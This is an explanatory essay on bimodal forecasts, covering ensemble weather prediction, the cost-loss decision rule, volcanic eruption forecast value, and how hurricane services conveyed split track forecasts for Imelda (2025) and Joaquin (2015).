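# Communicating forecasts that split between a severe outcome and nothing, from weather ensembles to advanced AI

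## What is a bimodal forecast and how does one arise?

A bimodal forecast has two separate likely outcomes and little probability between them. In statistics, a mode is a value around which probability gathers. Such forecasts occur in weather prediction and in the monitoring of other hazards, and they are hard to communicate when one outcome is a disaster and the other is an ordinary day. The average of the two describes something that will probably not happen, and a warning followed by an ordinary day can look like a mistake even if the forecasters judged the odds well. Debate about advanced AI looks similar, with some specialists expecting catastrophe and others expecting none.

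Early forecasts for Hurricane Imelda split in this way. Before dawn on 27 September 2025, Imelda was still a cluster of thunderstorms near the Ragged Islands in the Bahamas, with winds of about 35 miles per hour and no well-defined centre. *Potential Tropical Cyclone Nine Discussion Number 3* (2025), a technical note from the US National Hurricane Center, describes computer forecasts that stayed close together for three days and then diverged. Most of them turned the system east into the open Atlantic, because Hurricane Humberto, a far stronger storm, would pass on that side and break down the ridge of high pressure steering it. Two specialised hurricane models and several members of the American and European ensembles still brought it ashore in the southeastern United States.

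An ensemble is a set of forecasts for the same time, called members, each run from slightly different starting conditions or with a different model. Imelda's members gathered around two kinds of track, one ending on land and one at sea, and each of these was a mode. For a town on the Carolina coast, landfall was the severe outcome, the harmful event with a real probability, and the turn out to sea was the null outcome, in which that event does not happen. The Weather Prediction Center's *Hurricane Imelda* recounts that Humberto did weaken the ridge and Imelda did turn sharply east, so the Carolinas had no landfall. But the labels depend on where one lives. Bermuda had gusts of up to 86 miles per hour when the storm passed on the night of 1 October, according to The Eyewall's *2025 Atlantic Hurricane Season in review*. Reinhart's *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges*, a review by one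 of the Center's specialists, attributes the uncertainty of the early track forecasts to a "bifurcation" in the long-range guidance.

### From one starting point to two groups

Forecasters use ensembles because nobody knows the present state of the atmosphere exactly. Observations have gaps and errors, so many slightly different starting states fit them. A forecasting centre picks some of these states, runs its model forward from each to produce the ensemble's members, and treats the spread of results as a probability distribution. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which built the first such system in 1992, now runs 51 members four times a day out to 15 days (Ponzano, Joly and colleagues, 2025, *Bridging the gap between ensemble forecasting and end-user needs for decision-making*). In a standard ensemble of N members, each has the same weight, 1/N (*A barycenter-based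 approach for the multi-model ensembling of subseasonal forecasts*, 2023). The raw probability of an event is therefore the share of members in which it happens. If a storm makes landfall in 17 of 51 members, the raw probability of landfall is one in three.

The starting differences between ensemble members are tiny and at first hardly matter. In *Bimodality in ensemble forecasts of 2 m temperature*, Bertossa, Hitchcock and colleagues (2021) tracked how such differences grow in a simple model of the atmosphere, the three equations that Edward Lorenz published in 1963. They started 10,000 members from almost the same point. The members stayed close together for a while, then spread out and briefly formed two clumps. Much later they were scattered over the whole range of states the system visits in the long run, and from then on the forecast was no more useful than a table of averages.

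Ensemble members can spread apart without forming two clusters. If every gap between members doubled each day, a bell-shaped distribution would widen but stay bell-shaped. For the middle to empty out, the process must be nonlinear, meaning that the push on a member is not simply proportional to its position. About the simplest equation that produces this effect is dx/dt = x − x³. Here x is a storm's position relative to a dividing line, with a settled route out to sea at x = 1 and a settled route to the coast at x = −1. Near the line, x³ is negligible and the storm's distance from the line grows exponentially. Near either route, x³ cancels the growth and the storm stays there.

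If a very large ensemble starts as a bell curve centred on the line, with a standard deviation of 0.01, it is still a single bell after two units of time, but about seven times as wide. After five units, members that began at 0.01 and −0.01 have reached 0.83 and −0.83. The ensemble now has two peaks, near 0.9 and −0.9, each more than four times as high as the dip at the line. Which peak a member joins depends only on which side of zero it started on.

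### Physical causes

A tropical storm moves roughly with the deep layer of wind around it, called its steering flow. Its forecast track can split near a saddle point, where the wind is weak and air flows in along one axis and out in opposite directions along another. Torn, Elless and colleagues (2018), in *Tropical Cyclone Track Sensitivity in Deformation Steering Flow*, studied three storms in that position in the European ensemble: Debby (2012), Joaquin (2015) and Lionrock (2016). In each case the later track depended on small differences in the steering wind within 500 kilometres of where the storm started. These differences put the storm on one side or the other of the inflow axis in each ensemble member, and different winds then carried the members farther apart. Winds more than 500 kilometres away seemed to matter less, even when they belonged to weather systems the storm would later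 meet. Forecasts begun after the storm's side of the axis had become clear had considerably smaller errors and spread. Debby's members split three ways, towards the western Gulf of Mexico, the northern Gulf and Florida, so a forecast can have more than two branches.

Three storms chosen for their wide spread are limited evidence. Prince, Moskaitis and colleagues (2024) searched more broadly in *Sources of Tropical Cyclone Track Bifurcation in the Coamps-TC and GFS Ensembles* and found 34 forked forecasts in an experimental 21-member ensemble over the 2020 to 2022 seasons. They too traced the forks to small early differences in steering near a region of weak flow, which on average lay northwest of the storm. Most of the forked forecasts began with a weak system, either a tropical depression or a tropical storm.

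A threshold can make a forecast bimodal even when the weather doesn't split into two distinct patterns. Suppose all members of an ensemble predict 25 millimetres of precipitation over a city, and their temperatures form one narrow cluster around the melting point. In the colder members the water falls as snow and, by the usual ten-to-one rule of thumb, lies about 25 centimetres deep. In the warmer members it falls as rain. The temperature forecast has one mode, but the snow depth forecast has two, one at zero and one deep enough to close the roads. Slush and sleet fill some of the gap in practice, but whether a forecast is bimodal still depends on the quantity one chooses to forecast, and the quantity people care about is often one that changes abruptly at a threshold.

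A forecast can also split when a surface could be in either of two states, such as open water or sea ice. Open polar water keeps the air just above it near the freezing point because the ocean keeps supplying heat. Sea ice cuts off that supply, so the air can get much colder. In *Bimodality in Ensemble Forecasts of 2-Meter Temperature*, a follow-up to the 2021 work, Bertossa, Hitchcock and colleagues (2022) examined split forecasts for the Southern Ocean. The warmer mode was close to freezing at almost any time of year, while the colder mode varied with the seasons. They inferred that one group of members had open water and the other had ice. It is hard to think of another explanation that fits as well, though they could not tell whether the wind was moving the ice edge or just bringing air from the ice in some members and from the water in others.

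The explanations for their other cases are less settled. In a forecast for central South America, high pressure wrapped around the Andes and drew in polar air in one group of members, which matches a well-documented type of cold outbreak. In the other group it did not, and the region stayed much warmer. For the North Atlantic, the 2022 version pointed to breaking waves in the large-scale flow near the Gulf Stream. The journal version, *Coherent Bimodal Events in Ensemble Forecasts of 2-m Temperature* (Bertossa, Hitchcock and colleagues, 2023), instead pointed to the displacement of a persistent subtropical high. The events in the 2022 analysis included only about a tenth of the bimodal forecasts in weeks two and three, so the causes of most splits remain unknown.

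### How common bimodal forecasts are

The 2021 study is the main evidence on how often bimodal forecasts occur. Bertossa and colleagues examined air temperature two metres above the surface, the temperature ordinary weather forecasts report, in the European Centre's extended forecasts from December 2015 to January 2021. The centre issued these forecasts every Monday and Thursday, each with 50 members running 46 days ahead.

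To look for modes they first had to turn 50 separate numbers into a curve. They used a kernel density estimate, which places a small bell on each member's temperature and adds the bells together:

P(T) = 1/(n h √(2π)) × Σ exp[−½ ((T − Tᵢ)/h)²]

Here Tᵢ is the temperature in member i, n is the number of members and h sets the width of each small bell. A forecast counted as bimodal if the curve had two peaks with a dip between them, at least five members lay on each side of the dip, and at least one peak was more than 1.18 times as high as the bottom of the dip.

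The last two conditions are needed because 50 draws from an ordinary bell curve will often bunch in two places by luck. Bertossa and colleagues measured how often by drawing 10,000 artificial 50-member ensembles from distributions they had specified. With the two-peak rule alone, about 20 percent of ensembles from distributions with a single mode passed as bimodal. With all three conditions, about 5 percent did. Real but shallow splits remained hard to detect. Two equal bell curves must be more than about two standard deviations apart for their sum to have two modes, and the test became dependable only at a separation of around four.

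In the real forecasts, the rate was well above 5 percent over much of the globe and exceeded 30 percent in parts of central South America, the North Atlantic and the seas around the Antarctic Peninsula. Splits were more frequent in the winter hemisphere. They were also more frequent over oceans than over land, but wider over land. In much of Canada and northern Russia in winter, the two modes were more than 15 degrees Celsius apart on average. The density at a mode could be four times the density at the dip. The dip was near the ensemble mean, so the average of all the members was close to the least likely value between the two modes.

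The global averages are lower, at 9.1 percent of forecasts in the first week, 10.2 percent in weeks two and three, and 8.9 percent in weeks four and five. If 5 percent of single-mode forecasts pass the test by luck, about half of the forecasts flagged worldwide could be accidents, compared with about one in eight in a region with a 30 percent rate. The finding that some regions have high rates is therefore much more reliable than the flag on any single forecast. Bertossa and colleagues showed that the model's forecasts split often, but they left for later work whether observed temperatures fell in each mode as often as the members implied.

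Chance also affects the size of the groups. If a landfall has a true probability of 20 percent, an ideal 50-member ensemble will contain ten landfalls on average, but anywhere from five to fifteen would be unsurprising. An ideal ten-member ensemble would contain none about one time in nine. *Do probabilistic medium-range temperature forecasts need to allow for non-normality?*, from 2003, shows how extra peaks can appear in a smoothed ensemble when its members are widely spread, and warns against assuming they are real. A physical event that splits the members into the same groups over a wide area is better evidence. In the 2022 follow-up, such events typically covered between 150,000 and a million square kilometres and lasted around two days.

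### Disagreement between models and between experts

Some forecasts look split because separate models conflict, and others because a single model produces both outcomes. The guidance for Imelda contained both kinds of split. Some members of the European ensemble brought the storm ashore and others did not. They all came from the same modelling system, so the share that brought it ashore is an estimate of the probability of landfall. The two hurricane models that brought the storm ashore were separate models that conflicted with most of the others. When models conflict, at least one of them may simply be wrong, and counting them is a poor way to get a probability because several can share a flaw. Forecasters sometimes pool single runs from different centres into a "poor man's ensemble", and the two kinds of split are easy to confuse in a chart of the result. One remedy is to plot the sources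 separately. Norcross's Fox Weather column, *Florida, Southeast only feel edge effects from Imelda*, plotted the American, European and Google DeepMind forecasts as three families, each with its own fan of tracks. A wide fan then means uncertainty within a model, and a gap between fans means that the models conflict.

Experts can disagree even when each one's forecast has a single mode. Half a panel may think an event almost certain while the other half thinks it almost impossible, as some specialists do about the dangers of advanced AI, because they start from different assumptions. Polling more experts gives a better picture of opinion but doesn't sample more possible futures. Experts can also agree on a bimodal forecast, as when ten hurricane forecasters all give a storm an even chance of landfall.

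### False alarms, erroneous alerts and misses

A false alarm is a warning that was reasonable when issued but was followed by a null outcome. An erroneous alert is sent by human or technical mistake with no danger behind it, such as a drill message that goes out to the public as real. A miss is a severe outcome for which nobody issued a warning. Everyday speech uses "false alarm" for both the reasonable warning and the mistaken message, which is unfair to the people who issued the reasonable one. Suppose an ensemble's probabilities are sound and forecasters warn a coast whenever a third of the ensemble's members bring a hurricane ashore. Two out of three such warnings will end in a null outcome without anyone having made an error. The forecasters could avoid those false alarms by waiting until two thirds of the members agreed, but then the one landfall in every three such cases would be a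 miss, unless later forecasts moved towards the coast in time for a warning.

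## What goes wrong when a split forecast is reduced to one number?

Suppose a city has a 50-member ensemble forecast for tomorrow night's snow. Thirty members give about 1 inch and 20 give about 20 inches. Anyone who wants a single figure will probably take the average, (30 × 1 + 20 × 20) / 50 = 8.6 inches, but no member forecasts anything close to that.

Forecasters have a reason to use the mean. When the penalty for a wrong forecast is the square of the error, the mean has the lowest expected penalty of any single number. Here the mean is 8.6 inches, and its expected penalty is about 87, against 144 for a forecast of 1 inch. But the 1-inch forecast would be right six nights in ten, while the 8.6-inch forecast would always be wrong by at least 7.6 inches.

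An average can also work well. UCAR, the university consortium that manages the US National Center for Atmospheric Research, describes an ensemble for a Boston snowstorm whose members ranged from 3.5 to 51 inches. Boston got 24.9 inches, very close to the mean. Averaging a wide range of outcomes is harmless if those near the mean are likely, but in a split forecast they are unlikely.

Averaging can hide a danger even when every ensemble member predicts it. ECMWF's guide to its charts, *Basic ensemble Products*, describes an ensemble in which every member predicts an intense storm with gales, but in different places. The average map shows a shallow, spread-out low with weak winds. According to the guide, the mean works best for quantities such as temperature and pressure, which usually have a fairly symmetric distribution, though Bertossa and colleagues found many split temperature forecasts.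 For extreme weather, ECMWF recommends event probabilities instead.

### Adding a spread

A more careful forecaster might publish the mean together with the standard deviation, which for these 50 members is 19 × √(0.4 × 0.6), or about 9.3 inches. A reader given only those two numbers may well imagine a bell curve. That curve gives about a 29 percent chance of 5 to 12 inches, a range that contains no members. It gives about a 16 percent chance of more than 18 inches, compared with 40 percent in the ensemble, and an 18 percent chance of snowfall below zero. *Evaluating ensemble forecasts by the Ignorance score* (2014) points out that treating an ensemble as a bell curve discards any heavy tails, skew or multiple modes. Both numbers are correct, but even a statistician could not recover the two groups from them, and the error comes from the shape that the reader fills in.

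### The cost-loss rule

The harm this does depends on the decision. Suppose that closing the city costs $5 million, and that more than 18 inches of snow would do $20 million of damage to an open city, all of which closing would prevent. Call the cost of protecting C, the loss L and the probability of the big storm p. A city that closes pays C whatever the weather does. A city that stays open pays L with probability p and nothing otherwise, which averages pL. Closing is therefore cheaper on average when pL > C, or

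p > C/L

The fraction C/L is the cost-loss ratio. The snowy city has a ratio of 5/20, so acting is worthwhile when the probability is above 25 percent. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, traces the cost-loss model to the early twentieth century. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, apply it to a governor deciding whether to evacuate a coastal city before a possible hurricane.

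| What the city receives | Chance of more than 18 inches | Average cost of staying open | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of 8.6 inches | Not given | Unknown | Apparently to stay open |
| Bell curve | 16 percent | About $3 million | Stay open |
| All 50 members | 40 percent | $8 million | Close, for $5 million |

A city that relied on the bell curve would lose an extra $3 million on average each time it faced this forecast. Chance differences among the ensemble members are unlikely to reverse the choice. If the true probability is 40 percent, chance typically moves the share of members predicting the event by about seven percentage points in a 50-member ensemble, and the threshold is fifteen points away. A biased model is a bigger concern, because the rule requires probabilities that match how often the event happens. Richardson's remedy is to correct the probabilities using past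 forecasts.

Closing is the right decision here, even though there is a 60 percent chance of no storm. Over ten such nights, the city would on average spend $50 million on closures, six of them false alarms, but would suffer $80 million in damage if it always stayed open. A lower ratio of cost to loss justifies a higher share of false alarms. Someone with a ratio of 0.05 should act on a 6 percent chance, although about 94 of every 100 such actions will be unnecessary.

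In *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making*, Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026) warn against judging farmers' choices by one season's result. A farmer who buys drought-tolerant seed because of a forecast may harvest less in a wet year, and it's impossible to tell from the harvest alone whether the forecast helped. They suggest checking whether farmers who receive a forecast change their decisions.

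### One number for many users

Other users have different thresholds from the city's 25 percent. Richardson lists estimates for a few: 0.03 for raisin drying, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for the fuel that aircraft carry, and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. Users with ratios this low would act on the snow forecast even if they believed the bell curve's 16 percent. The bell curve leads to the wrong choice about the big storm only for ratios between 0.16 and 0.40, including the city's. But the bare mean could mislead everyone with a ratio below 0.40, because 8.6 inches looks safely below 18.

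A forecaster can choose a good single number for one known user. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) shows that someone with a cost-loss ratio of α should look at the 1 − α quantile, the value that the outcome has a 1 − α probability of staying below. For the same ensemble, the city should look at the 75th percentile, which is 20 inches, and a business with a ratio of 0.5 should look at the median, which is 1 inch.

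The same problem appears in measurements of real forecasts. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) reports which users would gain from one-day forecasts of unusual warmth, based on the ratio of the cost of protection to the loss it would prevent. A single forecast had value only for users with ratios between about 0.06 and 0.56, while an ensemble had value from 0.01 to 0.71. The single forecast had no value for users with the lowest ratios, who have the most to lose relative to the cost of protection.

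Aitken and colleagues applied this point to the Indian monsoon. Farmers who plant at the first rains can lose the crop if a dry spell follows. A 30 percent chance of such a false start may be too much for a family that lives on its harvest but acceptable to one that also earns a wage. A message that the true onset isn't expected within two weeks would not give either family the probability it needs to decide. In 2025 an Indian government programme instead sent weekly probabilities to 38 million farmers in 13 states.

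### Preparing for the average storm

Officials who prepare for an amount of snow between the two forecast outcomes may do worse than if they had done nothing. Say the city spends $2 million on enough ploughs and salt for 9 inches. If 1 inch falls, it has wasted most of the money. If 20 inches fall, suppose the ploughs cannot keep up and prevent only $4 million of the $20 million in damage. With a 40% chance of 20 inches, the average cost is $2 million + 0.4 × $16 million = $8.4 million, compared with 0.4 × $20 million = $8 million for doing nothing.

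A half measure can still be the better choice. If the same $2 million prevented $16 million of damage in the big storm, the average cost with the ploughs would be $3.6 million, less than with the closure. The choice depends on how each measure performs at 20 inches and what it costs at 1 inch. Performance at 9 inches is irrelevant because the ensemble gives that outcome no probability.

A staged plan can do better than any fixed one. Suppose the city pays $1 million tonight to put crews on standby and to tell parents that a decision will come at five in the morning. By then a new ensemble will put the chance of the storm at either 90 percent or about 7 percent, and the city will close only in the first case. There is a 40 percent chance of that, so the average cost is

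1 + 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 0.067 × 20 = $3.8 million

This is cheaper than closing tonight, even though the city will occasionally stay open and be hit by the storm. Such a plan often suits split forecasts because it eventually becomes clear which outcome to expect, as it did for the three tropical storms that Torn and colleagues studied.

Waiting doesn't help, however, if the new forecast can't change the decision. If the morning's probability would be either 30 or 50 percent, the city will close anyway and will have wasted its $1 million. Waiting also doesn't help if protection takes longer than the time left, as evacuating a long coastline may. The decision whether to wait therefore depends on how much the probability is likely to change, which few forecasts include. Messori, Jewson and Scher (2021), in *Decide now or wait for the next forecast?*, built a rule from this kind of information and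 tested it on real temperature forecasts. It led to better decisions than three simpler methods in most settings.

### The value of eruption forecasts

Volcanoes are an extreme case of the city's problem, because a closure costs little compared with the deaths it might prevent. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* (Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues, 2026) estimates what forecasts would have saved at five volcanoes. The forecasts came from a machine-learning model trained on seismic records from 24 other volcanoes. Every ten minutes, the model uses the previous 96 hours of seismic activity to produce a score between 0 and 1 for an eruption in the next 48 hours. Officials would close the volcano whenever the score passed a threshold τ.

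Their measure, Potential Economic Value, is the share of avoidable loss that the forecast prevents:

PEV(τ) = 1 − [C × b(τ) + L × m(τ)] / L

Here C is the cost of a false alarm, b the number of false alarms, L the loss from a missed eruption and m the fraction of eruptions missed. A perfect forecast scores 1, one no better than never acting scores 0, and one that does more harm than good scores below 0.

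The 2014 eruption of Ontake in Japan killed 63 people. Ardid and colleagues put the cost of a day's closure at $1 million and of missing the eruption at $400 million. The model would have caught the eruption and raised 40 false alarms. If each false alarm caused one day's closure, the value of the forecasts is 1 − 40/400, or 0.9, which matches the 90 percent saving they report. The result depends on one eruption and an assumed loss, and with a loss of $40 million the same forecasts would have saved nothing.

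Savings elsewhere were smaller. At Whakaari in New Zealand, where 22 people died in 2019, the model cut costs by 36 percent over about a decade with five eruptions. The figures for Ruapehu (46 percent) and Copahue (40 percent) depend on hypothetical disasters, since neither volcano has had a recent mass-casualty eruption. For Bezymianny in Russia, where the main danger is ash in the path of aircraft, the best value was 0.38. Ardid and colleagues conclude that reducing misses matters more than overall accuracy, which follows fairly directly from ratios as low as 0.025 at Whakaari and 0.0025 at Ontake.

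The most profitable threshold at Whakaari was 0.89, but by the cost-loss rule a trustworthy probability would justify closure at about 0.025, so officials could not use the model's score directly as a probability. Ardid and colleagues could find the best threshold only in hindsight, and they recommend starting at 0.65 to 0.70, where the forecasts kept their value over a wide range of costs. Their reported saving of about $220 million for Whakaari is more than twice the cost of five missed eruptions at their listed $20 million each, so the percentages are safer to compare than the dollar sums.

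Comparing the model with never acting also overstates the model's value. Richardson's standard measure uses the cheaper of always and never acting as its baseline. At Ontake that is still never acting, because closing the summit for two years would have cost over $700 million. But Whakaari already had official alert levels, which the calculation ignores. Machine learning also did not always improve much on simpler methods. A simple measure of seismic amplitude scored 0.47 at Whakaari against 0.75 for the best model, but both scored 0.38 at Bezymianny.

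Ardid and colleagues also cite the 1976 evacuation around La Soufrière as one that people later judged justified although no eruption followed. They place it on Saint Vincent, which has a volcano of that name, but the evacuation took place on Guadeloupe, as is clear from the title of the work they cite for it. The error doesn't affect their calculations, which leave La Soufrière out.

Their account of how people judged the evacuation is also too simple. *Improving crisis decision-making at times of uncertain volcanic unrest (Guadeloupe, 1976)* (Komorowski, Hincks and colleagues, 2015) reports that the authorities moved about 70,000 people on 15 August and kept them away for four to six months. The volcano produced 26 explosions of steam and old rock over nine months, but the feared eruption of fresh magma never came and nobody died. Some islanders still think the evacuation was unnecessary.

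Hincks, Komorowski and colleagues (2014), in *Retrospective analysis of uncertain eruption precursors at La Soufrière volcano, Guadeloupe, 1975–77*, reconstructed the odds for 31 August 1976 from the evidence available at the time. They put the chance of no eruption at about 50 percent and of a magmatic eruption at about 40 percent, the same as for the big storm in the snow example. They conclude that such an analysis could have supported the evacuation. However, the experts whose judgements they used knew how the crisis had ended, which may have affected the figures.

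### Limits of the rule

The cost-loss rule minimises average cost over many decisions, but a single loss may be too large to recover from. The National Research Council's *Completing the Forecast* (2006) gives the example of a New York shop that orders winter coats according to the odds of a cold season. One very warm winter could bankrupt the shop before better years make up the loss. The shop can insure against a warm winter, or it can treat bankruptcy as worse than the dollars lost when deciding how many coats to order.

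Richardson shows how such a weight changes the threshold. Utility runs from 0 for the worst outcome, staying open in the storm, to 1 for the best, staying open with no storm. The city should close when the probability of the storm exceeds 1 − U, where U is the utility of paying for the closure. A city that cares only about average cost has U = 0.75, which gives the familiar 25 percent threshold. A city that especially wants to avoid a $20 million bill might set U at 0.9, which lowers the threshold to 10 percent.

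This method also helps with losses that have no price. An official only has to decide how likely a disaster must be before she would pay for protection, which is easier than putting a price on the loss. Official values of a life range from $2.7 million in New Zealand to $12.5 million in the United States. If the big storm would also kill two people in an open city, the threshold falls to about 20 percent using the New Zealand value and about 11 percent using the American one. At a 40 percent chance of the storm, the city should close under either value, so the choice of value matters only when the forecast is near the threshold.

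The calculation should also include the trust lost after false alarms. In the snow example, that loss would have to be worth more than $5 million per false alarm for staying open to be the better choice. Few organisations have made such a calculation explicit. *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (2025) describes a search that found no weather decisions already written down as cost functions.

The rule is hardest to apply when one decision binds many people. A farmer can use a probability to make his own choice, but officials who close a city decide for everyone in it. At Whakaari, tour operators would pay for most closures, while the lives saved would be those of visitors and guides. Adding up all the costs and losses gives a single threshold, but it doesn't settle whether the operators should pay. Officials can make that political choice before a forecast arrives.

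## How do weather services tell people that a storm will either hit or miss?

An official applying the cost-loss rule needs a probability for a particular place, which the best-known hurricane graphic in the United States doesn't give. It shows a single expected track inside a cone that widens with time. Weather services also publish probability maps, sets of scenarios and written discussions, which keep more of the information in an ensemble but are harder to read. Forecasters relied on several of these products when Hurricane Joaquin threatened the East Coast in 2015, and again for Imelda in 2025.

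### The hurricane cone

The National Hurricane Center builds the cone around its official forecast, which gives one position for the storm's centre at each of several times up to five days ahead. The cone is the outline of a set of circles, one around each position. The National Hurricane Center (2026) sizes each circle so that two thirds of its forecast errors over the previous five years would fit inside. For the Atlantic in 2026, the radius is 39 nautical miles at one day ahead, 95 at three days and 200 at five days.

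These radii are the same for every storm in the season, so the cone is just as wide when a storm's ensemble members all follow one route as when they split. If half the members put a storm 300 nautical miles west of its official five-day forecast position and the other half put it 300 nautical miles east, the five-day circle would contain no members. Henson (2015) pointed out in *Why Did the ECMWF Forecast Joaquin So Well?* that the cone for Hurricane Joaquin did not show how sharply the leading models differed.

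Even in an ordinary forecast, the storm's centre should fall outside a given circle one time in three, and wind and rain reach well beyond the centre. Gina Eosco, who directs the Weather Program Office at the Center's parent agency, told PreventionWeb that people treat the cone as an area of concern and a cue to keep following the forecast. That is sensible for anyone inside the cone, but it doesn't help people in the path of a branch of the forecast that the cone leaves out.

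In 2026 the Center began showing hurricane and tropical storm warnings for inland areas as well as the coast on its standard cone graphic. It also began testing an experimental cone made of ellipses, which treat errors in a storm's speed separately from errors in its direction. The Center expects the storm's centre to fall inside each ellipse 90 percent of the time, but that depends on how it combines the two kinds of error. An ellipse that only reached the 90th percentile in each direction would hold the centre about 74 percent of the time if the errors were independent and followed bell curves. Both cones take their width from past storms, so neither would widen when a forecast split between a hit and a miss.

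### Probability maps

The Center's wind-speed probabilities are closer to what a decision-maker needs. They give the chance that a place will have winds of at least 34, 50 or 64 knots (hurricane force). On the afternoon of 30 September 2015, the highest chance of hurricane-force winds from Joaquin was 62 percent, on San Salvador Island in the Bahamas (Masters and Henson, 2015, *Joaquin Approaching Bahamas; Possible U.S. Landfall This Weekend*). A hotel owner there could compare that figure with the hotel's cost-loss ratio.

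These probabilities have a weakness when the forecast is split. The Center calculates them by simulating many storms whose tracks scatter around the official one about as widely as past errors did, with some allowance for disagreement between models. If the official track runs between two branches, the simulated storms cluster between them too. The probabilities therefore partly reflect the official track, even though they look like ensemble probabilities.

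The Center's storm surge map, which it extended to Hawaii in 2026, uses a similar set of simulations. For each place, it shows the water depth that the surge has a 10 percent chance of exceeding, which the Center describes as a reasonable worst case.

Snowfall maps use the same idea. The National Weather Service publishes a low-end map, showing the amount a storm has a 90 percent chance of exceeding, and a high-end map, showing the amount it has a 10 percent chance of exceeding. For the city in the earlier example, with 30 members near 1 inch and 20 near 20 inches, the maps would show about 1 and 20 inches, which is far better than showing the 8.6-inch average. But a forecast spread evenly from 1 to 20 inches would produce maps showing about 3 and 18 inches, and few readers would guess from the maps that the first forecast had no members in between. The high-end map can also leave out the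 severe outcome. If only 4 of the 50 members had the big storm, its probability would be 8 percent, and both maps would show about 1 inch.

Maps made directly from ensemble members avoid some of this. ECMWF publishes strike probabilities, which give the share of members whose storm passes close to each place. Titley describes a similar product at Britain's Met Office, which combines its own ensemble with the European and American ones for a total of 108 members. When the forecast splits, these maps show two bands with a gap between them, so the reader can see both branches. But the colours can mislead, because each band's colour reflects only its own share of the members and may suggest a modest risk.

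A probability can also change gradually as evidence comes in. Before the January 2015 snowstorm, the ECMWF's forecast chance of heavy snow in New York fell from 80 to 60 to 40 percent.

### Scenarios and written discussions

Another method is to sort the members into a few groups and describe each one. ECMWF sorts its members into at most six groups by their pressure pattern over Europe and displays one real member from each. ECMWF (2014) calls the groups "alternative scenarios", where a scenario is a described course of events that stands for a group of members. For forecasts three to seven days ahead, the US Weather Prediction Center similarly groups a combined pool of American, Canadian and European members. It also shows how many members each model contributed to each group, so users can tell whether the split is within the models or between them.

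A scenario comes from real ensemble members, so unlike an average, it describes weather that a model produced. But a grouping method will divide members into groups even when they form one continuous spread, so two scenarios do not prove that the ensemble has two modes.

The US Storm Prediction Center forecasts the chance of an event separately from its strength. Its outlooks give the probability of a tornado within 25 miles of a point, and they also mark areas where any storms that form could be unusually severe. The same approach would work well for the snow example. A forecast could give a 40 percent chance of the big storm and an amount of about 20 inches if it comes, without suggesting an amount in between.

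The most complete account of a split hurricane forecast is usually the written discussion that the Hurricane Center issues every six hours with its official track. In it, the forecaster can describe each model's route, explain why the routes differ and say how much confidence the track deserves. But many more people see the map than read the discussion. Ocean Navigator gives the example of Tropical Storm Erika, a few weeks before Joaquin. The official track took Erika towards Florida, while the discussions prominently mentioned that the storm might not survive that long. The storm died out first, and the Center never issued a watch or warning for Florida, but some residents who had prepared were still upset with the forecast.

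### Hurricane Joaquin, 2015

Joaquin formed northeast of the Bahamas on the night of 27 September. Early on Tuesday the 29th it was a weak tropical storm, and in *Tropical Storm Joaquin Discussion Number 6* (2015) the National Hurricane Center called its confidence in the track beyond two days "extremely low". By that afternoon the models had split between two routes. HWRF, an American hurricane model, and the British global model forecast a track over the East Coast, while the European model and the main American global model, the GFS, forecast one well offshore. According to Discussion Number 8, the official forecast "lies between these possibilities".

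An experimental ensemble at Pennsylvania State University split in the same way. *Prediction and predictability of Hurricane Joaquin (2015)* (Weng, Zhang and Melhauser, 2016) reports that the storm made landfall on the East Coast in nearly half of the 60 members, which started from conditions on Tuesday morning, and went out to sea in the rest.

Late on Tuesday the GFS forecast shifted west. In Discussion Number 9 the forecasters moved the official track west too, though not as far as the average of the models, and wrote that it was too soon to say what effects, "if any", Joaquin would have on the United States. On Wednesday morning the European model (ECMWF) was almost the only one that kept the storm offshore. *Hurricane Joaquin Discussion Number 11* (2015) explains that the forecasters leaned towards the majority but placed their track east of the centre of the model tracks "out of deference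 to the ECMWF". Some deference was reasonable, because in 2012 that model had been the first to forecast Hurricane Sandy's turn into the New Jersey coast.

The contrast between the European model and the rest came from single high-resolution runs, one per model. The ensembles disagreed much less. Masters and Henson (2015), in *Hurricane Warnings for the Bahamas From Joaquin*, compared the European model's 50 members with the GFS's 20, both started on Tuesday evening. In each ensemble, a majority of members took the storm toward North Carolina and the mid-Atlantic states, and a few took it out to sea. The single runs therefore made the forecast look like a matter of choosing the right model, when much of the split was within each ensemble.

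On Wednesday morning, Discussion Number 10 noted that Joaquin's track seemed to depend on how far southwest the storm went in the next day or two. The farther it went, the later it would meet the low-pressure system that might pull it ashore. Masters and Henson picked out the four European members that had best matched the storm's movements over the previous 12 hours, and three of them forecast a miss for the United States. Four members are too few to settle a forecast, but most of them were right.

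The mid-Atlantic forecast was most threatening on Wednesday afternoon, when the forecasters made "a major westward adjustment" in the 5 p.m. discussion and put the storm's centre over southern Maryland five days later. They still had low confidence because "one normally excellent model" kept Joaquin far from the coast. An hour earlier, the National Weather Service's *Hurricane Joaquin Briefing* (2015) had shown emergency managers the GFS ensemble and the wind probabilities as well as the official track. Its key messages included that it was too early to forecast effects at any given place, and that a storm heading for land might arrive faster than the graphic indicated. From the second message, officials responsible for evacuation could see that they might have less time than the track map showed if the storm did hit.

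At 11 p.m. the forecasters wrote in Discussion Number 13 that the European model "remains the outlier". A research aircraft had just finished sampling the air around the storm, and its data went into the next model runs. By 5 a.m. on Thursday the tracks forecast by the GFS and the British model had moved several hundred miles east, and the forecasters suggested that the new data might be the reason. The official track moved only a little, which left it west of the models' average after a day and a half east of it. By late afternoon, in Discussion Number 16, the forecasters were "becoming optimistic" for the Carolinas and the mid-Atlantic states. By that night none of the models still showed a landfall, and in Discussion Number 17 the forecasters reported a growing threat to Bermuda.

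| Forecast issued | Models bringing Joaquin to the US coast | Models keeping it offshore | Official position five days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 5 p.m. | HWRF, British | European, GFS | About 270 miles off Cape Hatteras |
| Wednesday 5 p.m. | GFS, British, Canadian, US Navy | European | Southern Maryland |
| Thursday 5 a.m. | HWRF, GFDL (a second hurricane model), GFS (towards Long Island) | European, British | About 45 miles off New Jersey |
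| Thursday 5 p.m. | Canadian, GFDL, US Navy | European, GFS, British, HWRF | East of Nantucket |
| Thursday 11 p.m. | None | All | Open ocean south of Nova Scotia |

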